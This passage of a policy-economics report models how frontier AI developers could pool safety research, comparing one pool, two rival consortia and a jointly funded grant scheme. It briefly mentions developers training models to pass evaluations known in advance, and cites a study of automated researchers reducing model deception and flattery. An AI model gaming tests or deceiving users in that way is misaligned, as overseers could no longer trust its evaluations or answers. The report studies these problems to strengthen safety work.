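These conditions make abuse harder, but they may also leave honest companies unsure whether they are protected. A delay that reduces a real danger can also give a struggling company time to catch up, so a court might doubt that the delay was only for safety. A Just Security article predicts that the safeguards will work, though its authors belong to an institute that advised on the bill and supports it. Some of the Chamber's experts would rather Congress not legislate, because agency guidance is easier to correct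 than a statute.

Felstead regards a legal duty as the cleanest solution for an agreed pause. If a statute required every developer to stop at a specified level of danger, the companies would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement with each other, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Joint research would not need such a duty, since participants can share their findings and still compete on when to release their models.

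## Applying the results to a pool for frontier AI safety research

Whether one pool or several would suit frontier AI depends on how many developers there are, how much of their research leaks, how much it helps them win customers and how much the companies differ. The number of developers is easy to count, but estimating the other three involves some guessing.

### Inputs for the models

The Frontier Model Forum has six members, whereas Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three laboratories. Choosing six firms is convenient because they can split into two equal pools, but the number of firms affects whether one pool or two does better. When results add up, one pool does better for four firms, and two pools usually do better for eight.

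Leakage varies with the kind of work. A published safety method gives competitors most of what they need, so β might be about 0.8. It might be 0.2 for a training recipe that a company keeps secret, though both figures are guesses. Secret knowledge spreads partly through people who change jobs. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million. The package shows how much Meta valued one employee, but we can't infer from it how much of Apple's research went with him. The formulas also treat β as fixed, although developers partly determine it when they decide what to publish.

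Customers will pay for some kinds of safety. A company that lets an AI model handle its accounts wants one that follows instructions and doesn't invent figures. Few customers would pay extra for a model that is less likely to cause a catastrophe, because the catastrophe would reach them whichever model they used. Felstead thinks developers may have some profit motive for safety if they fear regulation or their customers demand it, but expects a race to distort that motive. Felstead reports that Jan Leike, who resigned in 2024 as OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend), said safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". This is one departing manager's opinion, but it suggests that safety sold less well than new features.

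The companies also differ in strength, and the leader has the most to lose by disclosing. In Gan's model, a laboratory one year ahead of two equal competitors has a 55 per cent chance of winning the main commercial prize. If it disclosed findings that let the others catch up, its chance would fall to one in three. Gan set the value of a lead to make the model reproduce an assumed pace of research, so these percentages are not measurements.

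### The calculation for six developers

If the members of each pool share all their results and set their budgets jointly, and different laboratories' findings add up, the earlier score T, which rises with each firm's accessible research, is 36 for one pool and 9(4 − 3β)(1 + β) for two pools of three with leakage β. If the research wins customers, T for two pools is 36.0 with no leakage, 36.7 at β = 0.2, 33.8 at β = 0.5 and 25.9 at β = 0.8. The number of pools hardly matters until leakage is high. Whether firms pool at all matters much more, because T never exceeds 12.3 for six separate firms.

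If the research only reduces a harm common to all firms, each firm gets (1 + β)/4 as much from two pools as from one. With two pools, each firm does half as much research, and it can use only its own pool's half of the total and whatever leaks from the other half.

Many kinds of safety work probably lie between these cases. If an extra sale by a competitor lowers the price of a firm's own product by s dollars instead of one, the score becomes

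T = k[k + β(n − k)][2 − s + s(1 − β)(n − k)]

The table shows how two pools of three compare with one pool of six, which counts as 100 per cent in each column.

| Leakage (β) | Wins customers, results add up | Wins customers, spending adds up | Products compete half as closely (s = 0.5), results add up | Only reduces a common harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 102% | 170% | 54% | 30% |
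| 0.5 | 94% | 125% | 56% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 80% | 54% | 45% |

The comparison between one pool and two depends less on leakage than on how much the laboratories' ideas overlap and how they compete for customers. Two pools can score twice as high as one if the laboratories are working through the same list of ideas. One pool is clearly ahead if their products serve partly different buyers or if the research wins no customers at all.

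A joint budget also matters. The Frontier Model Forum exchanges information but doesn't set its members' research budgets. If six developers shared every finding within their pool but each set its own budget, one pool would score 6 for research that wins customers, and two pools would score 12.2 at β = 0.2. Sharing all commercially valuable findings through the Forum could therefore reduce research unless members also agreed to fund that research.

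These figures illustrate how the answer depends on the inputs. They don't forecast what six real companies would do, because the firms in the formulas are identical, keep to their agreements and know what their research will deliver. A score of 36 instead of 26 doesn't mean a proportional fall in AI accidents, because nobody knows how much danger an extra unit of safety research removes.

### Which work suits which arrangement

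The two middle columns of the next table are guesses.

| Kind of work | Does it win customers? | How much leaks? | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Hardly | Little, unless companies report | One pool with as many developers as possible |
| Evaluations | A little | Most of what testers publish | One shared collection of tests, used by independent testers |
| Interpretability | A little | A lot | Independent teams with common funding |
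| Alignment training | Often | General findings more than exact recipes | Rival pools or separate firms, with shared tests |
| Security | Sometimes | Little, and leaks can help attackers | One closed exchange of warnings, with separate defences |

Incident reports suit a single pool because each company sees different accidents. Suppose a rare fault has a 10 per cent chance of appearing at any one developer in a given year. Members of a pool of three have a 27 per cent chance of hearing about it that year, compared with 47 per cent in a pool of six. The main obstacle is that reporting can embarrass a company or expose it to legal risk, so the pool might remove company names before circulating reports.

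Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. A shared set lets people compare models, but if everyone uses the same tests, everyone will miss the same problems. Developers could also train their models to pass tests they know in advance. Independent testers should therefore add their own tests and keep some secret.

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model's internal workings produce its answers. No method is clearly the best, so the argument for trying several approaches applies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that universities may be particularly well suited to part of this work. But outside teams need access to the internals of capable models, which companies may refuse to give. Felstead's list of possible collaborations includes building models jointly for safety research. A pool could let outside teams study one of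 these models without giving them access to any member's product.

Alignment training is harder to pool because it often makes a model more useful as well as safer. If one company's model becomes better at following instructions, it can take customers from the others. In the table of scores, two pools score clearly higher than one when little of this research leaks and the laboratories are trying similar ideas. Companies could compete on training methods and still use common tests, so that no company can simply claim its own method works best.

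Security work protects a model from theft and misuse. Publishing an unrepaired weakness would help attackers, so members need a private channel for warning each other quickly. Each company should also keep its own security staff, since firms that receive other firms' warnings are tempted to do less themselves. If thieves could do the same damage with any member's model, the risk depends mostly on the least secure company, so the pool should help that company before the most secure one.

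### Safety research that also makes models more capable

In the standard models, safety and capability are separate products of research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an example of a design that improves both. AI models that write out their reasoning before answering perform better, and they are easier to oversee because people can read the reasoning. In other cases a safer design performs worse, and research can reduce the loss in performance.

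A finding that improves both safety and capability is a problem for a pool because its discoverer has a commercial reason to withhold it, and members who receive it can build more powerful systems sooner. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* advises funders to be more reluctant to support work that does harm as well as good. A pool could ask reviewers to estimate both effects before it pays for a project, although the review notes that research success is hard to predict.

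Gan finds that if every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by racing. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others, so each laboratory would take full account of the danger its research added. In a calibration with three laboratories, they would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. The period from AI that automates engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists would last 69 months instead of 18.

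Real publication would fall well short of this. Gan points out that companies release findings late and keep some private, and that foreign competitors can read what they publish. A safety pool would share only a small part of its members' capability research. That sharing could speed everyone up without removing the reward for getting ahead. Gan's result is therefore a weak argument for sharing dual-purpose findings unless the companies also share the rest of their capability research.

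### When safer models tempt firms to move faster

A safety discovery can also lead companies to take more risk, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe in which companies choose between safety and performance. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company. Each company can now build an equally capable system with less risk, or give up some of that added safety for a more capable one. If they all choose the second option to beat each other, competition can cancel the whole safety gain.

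The result changes if companies are already at a point where improving performance further would be extremely expensive. Any safety improvement then reduces risk, because companies can't easily use it to gain performance. Careless companies are more likely to be at that point, so a small safety discovery may help more in a careless industry than in a moderately careful one.

Gan estimates how large the effect might be for three laboratories that initially put half their computing power into capability research and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and nothing else changed, that chance would fall to 63 per cent. But the laboratories respond by putting 61 per cent of their computing power into capability research, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. For the larger improvements Gan tried, this response also offset between a quarter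 and about a third of the gain. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that better safety research can encourage restraint instead. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond a safety threshold. If both stay level with the threshold, they avoid the danger and their profits still grow as safety improves. They earn at least as much by doing this together as by racing together if

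λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the effective yearly rate of disaster when both firms race, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the yearly growth in profits when both race. (This β measures harm from a competitor's progress, not the spillover.) Suppose profits grow by 5 per cent a year when both race. If safety advances at a fifth of top speed, restraint is worthwhile when the risk of disaster is at least 4 per cent a year. At four-fifths of top speed, a risk of 1 per cent is enough. But Fudenberg and Koh also show that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances very fast, because each firm may still race if it expects the other to.

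Risk compensation weakens the case for every research pool, but it has little bearing on how many pools to have. If faster development cancels a third of any safety gain, an arrangement that produces twice the gain of another still produces twice the net gain.

### Pools don't reduce the number of racers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied how the number of development teams affects the risk of an AI disaster in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each of n teams has a skill between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins the race, and its system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 if a competitor's success would be as bad as a disaster.

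If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), capped at 1. The next table uses this formula and the formulas for better-informed teams, with μ = 2.

| Racing teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Every team knows all the skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, enmity 1 | 67% chance of disaster | 71% | 72% |
| Three, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
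| Two, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Six, enmity 0.5 | 33% | 51% | 50% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually makes the race safer. The exception is when skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, having more teams makes the winner less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

This result gives little direct support for a consolidated research pool. Six developers in one safety pool still build and sell their own models, so they race as six teams. A pool could help by lowering enmity, for instance if members trusted each other more or shared the rewards of success. In the table, halving enmity among six teams reduces the danger about as much as merging them into three. Nobody has shown that joint safety research would come close to halving enmity.

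The table also suggests that members should be careful about revealing how advanced their models are, because a team that learns it is nearly level with a competitor has more reason to skimp on safety. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modified the model so that luck also affects who wins. For two states with a dangerous military technology, they found that openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that firms have more trouble holding back when they can hide their progress for a while.

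The disagreement is partly about what firms can do with the information. In Armstrong's model, teams choose a safety level once, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can see each other move and respond. A safety pool could share test methods and accident reports without ranking its members' unreleased models. If it also revealed capabilities, members would need some way to respond to bad news with restraint, which would raise the legal problems of an agreed pause.

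Emery-Xu and colleagues also examined a case where the losing side can cause a disaster too. Each side then benefits less from its own care. When enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own capability, each puts 45 per cent less into safety if both sides' safety counts equally than if only the winner's counts. Every frontier developer tests potentially dangerous models, so that case is probably more realistic for AI, and it strengthens the argument for a binding joint budget.

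### Shared assumptions and automated researchers

Several pools add less variety if their directors think alike. In the earlier example, two directors who shared the conventional view half the time both dismissed the right approach 19.5 per cent of the time. Adding more directors like them could never bring the chance that everyone dismisses it below 15 per cent. Adding just one outsider to the original two would cut that chance to 5.9 per cent, if the outsider's judgement were completely independent but no better than theirs.

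AI systems can now do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked automated researchers to propose training methods and data for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the problems and largely preserved the models' general abilities. These methods also worked on tests that the automated researchers had not used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting from human researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

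Cheaper research makes it easier to try several approaches at once. In the earlier example, testing two ideas together was worthwhile if a year's delay cost more than about 1.7 times as much as a test. If automation cut the price of a test by 90 per cent, testing both together would be worthwhile if a year's delay cost more than about a sixth of the test's original price. Avoiding duplication, one of the main benefits of a consolidated pool, would then be worth much less.

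Automation doesn't settle how many pools there should be, though. Lower research costs raise the amount of research under every arrangement but don't change the scores for six firms. Two pools that use the same model as their researcher may also make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing benchmarks can measure, so a human team may still have to notice a new danger and work out how to test for it. Someone also has to check the automated researchers' work.

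### Developers outside the pool

No likely pool would include every capable developer. Meta belongs to the Forum but would be outside the first round of the planned Standards Authority. Chinese companies are outside both, and so are many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An open-weight developer can't recall a model after release, so it needs safety methods that still work after other people modify the model.

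Suppose eight developers each have a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a serious accident. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 14.9 per cent. If six of the developers form a pool and halve their own risk, that chance falls to 9.6 per cent. If the pool also publishes its methods and the other two developers halve their risk by adopting them, it falls to 7.7 per cent. A method kept secret within the pool reduces the total risk less when more of that risk comes from developers outside the pool.

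Excluding weaker developers may also make them act less safely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponents had done. Unlike the participants, companies have boards and lawyers, but they also have far more money at stake.

Sharing capabilities with outsiders is riskier than sharing protection. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A pool that helped it catch up could therefore remove a reason for caution. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a possible exchange between states in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the weaker side agrees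 not to pursue a dangerous technology. Companies that made the same bargain might be agreeing to limit competition, so governments would probably have to arrange it.

### The arguments for one pool and for two

Supporters of one pool can cite the last column of the six-firm table. A catastrophe that affects everyone is a common harm, and for research against it, two pools give each developer less than half of what one gives. The industry also has few enough companies for members to notice who isn't contributing. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 experts, one anonymous participant proposed a mutual insurance company owned by the developers, who would police each other, set minimum standards and work together on safety research.

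A mutual insurer could make members care about each other's accidents, since all of them would pay the claims. But it could also make each member care less about its own. If six members split the cost of a $6 billion accident equally, the company responsible would pay only $1 billion. To offset this, the mutual would have to charge careless members much higher premiums, which would require inspectors who can judge unreleased models.

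Rivalry for customers isn't the only argument for two pools. When one organisation pays for all the research and decides which dangers matter, a mistake or a quiet agreement to avoid a subject can spread across the industry. A second pool could test the first pool's claims and would gain prestige by finding something the first had missed. Regulators would also have another source of advice, as California did when independent suppliers proved that better exhaust controls were possible.

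But splitting six companies leaves only three in each pool, and the three strongest might choose each other. The weaker pool would then have fewer results and could take more risks to catch up. If both pools hired from the same small group of researchers, they might also overlook most of the same problems. Universities, government testers or independently run teams could check a single pool's work without dividing the companies' findings.

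Critics of a single pool can reply that its committee may slowly erode the independence of the teams it funds. That is a real danger if developers control the committee and can cut off money after an unwelcome result. The Health Effects Institute avoided this by putting independent scientists in charge, but its findings didn't reveal any carmaker's new products, whereas AI developers would be asking a pool to examine their most valuable secrets.

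### Three designs

The six companies could set up one institute with its own laboratory and research director. They could also form two rival consortia, each with three members and its own results. Or all six could pay fixed dues into one fund, and an independent board would give long-term grants to two teams with different approaches. The teams would publish their findings, except details that would help attackers.

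To compare the designs, suppose that each research director pursues the right approach 70 per cent of the time and that two directors' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. The institute always succeeds if it pursues the right approach. Each consortium or funded team has half the institute's budget, so it may fail even with the right approach. If only one consortium succeeds, there is a 50 per cent chance that its method reaches the other. The table gives the chance that a given one of the six developers gets a working method.

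| Chance that a half-budget team succeeds with the right approach | One institute | Two rival consortia | One fund with two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| 80% | 70% | 65% | 74% |
| 60% | 70% | 52% | 63% |

In this example, the fund always does better than the rival consortia because it gives every developer both teams' results. The institute does best when splitting the money would greatly weaken each team, as it might for research that needs a very large training run or an expensive secure facility. This is less likely for interpretability or new evaluations, where small teams can do useful work and automated researchers are making parallel projects cheaper.

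The table gives all three designs the same total budget. This understates the case for the consortia when research wins customers, because rivalry could lead them to spend more, as when two pools work through the same list of ideas. The consortia would therefore suit methods that make a company's own model more reliable, but the companies may prefer to develop those separately anyway. The table also leaves out outsiders, who could use the fund's published work but might wait years for a consortium's methods to leak.

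The designs also carry different risks of collusion. At a joint institute, staff from all six companies would meet constantly, and the companies would control the research programme. Separate consortia would reduce this contact, but three leading companies could still agree to hold back a safety feature. A fund needs little contact between the companies if its board is independent. The board would still need to know what dangers the companies are seeing, and an incident exchange staffed by outsiders could supply that information without revealing the companies' launch plans.

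Companies might pay their dues to the fund but refuse it access to their best models. The board could make access a condition of membership, but a leading company confident in its own safety work might then leave and read the published results for free. To make staying worthwhile, the fund could give members early help applying new methods to their own models. The public would still get the findings at the same time as members.

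How the board divides the money also matters. Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that subsidising a developer that cares much more about safety than the others can do more good than subsidising any of its competitors. The result depends on how the developers' risks combine. If the least careful company determines the overall risk, the fund may do more good by helping that company adopt existing safety methods, even if its researchers would discover less with the money than researchers elsewhere.
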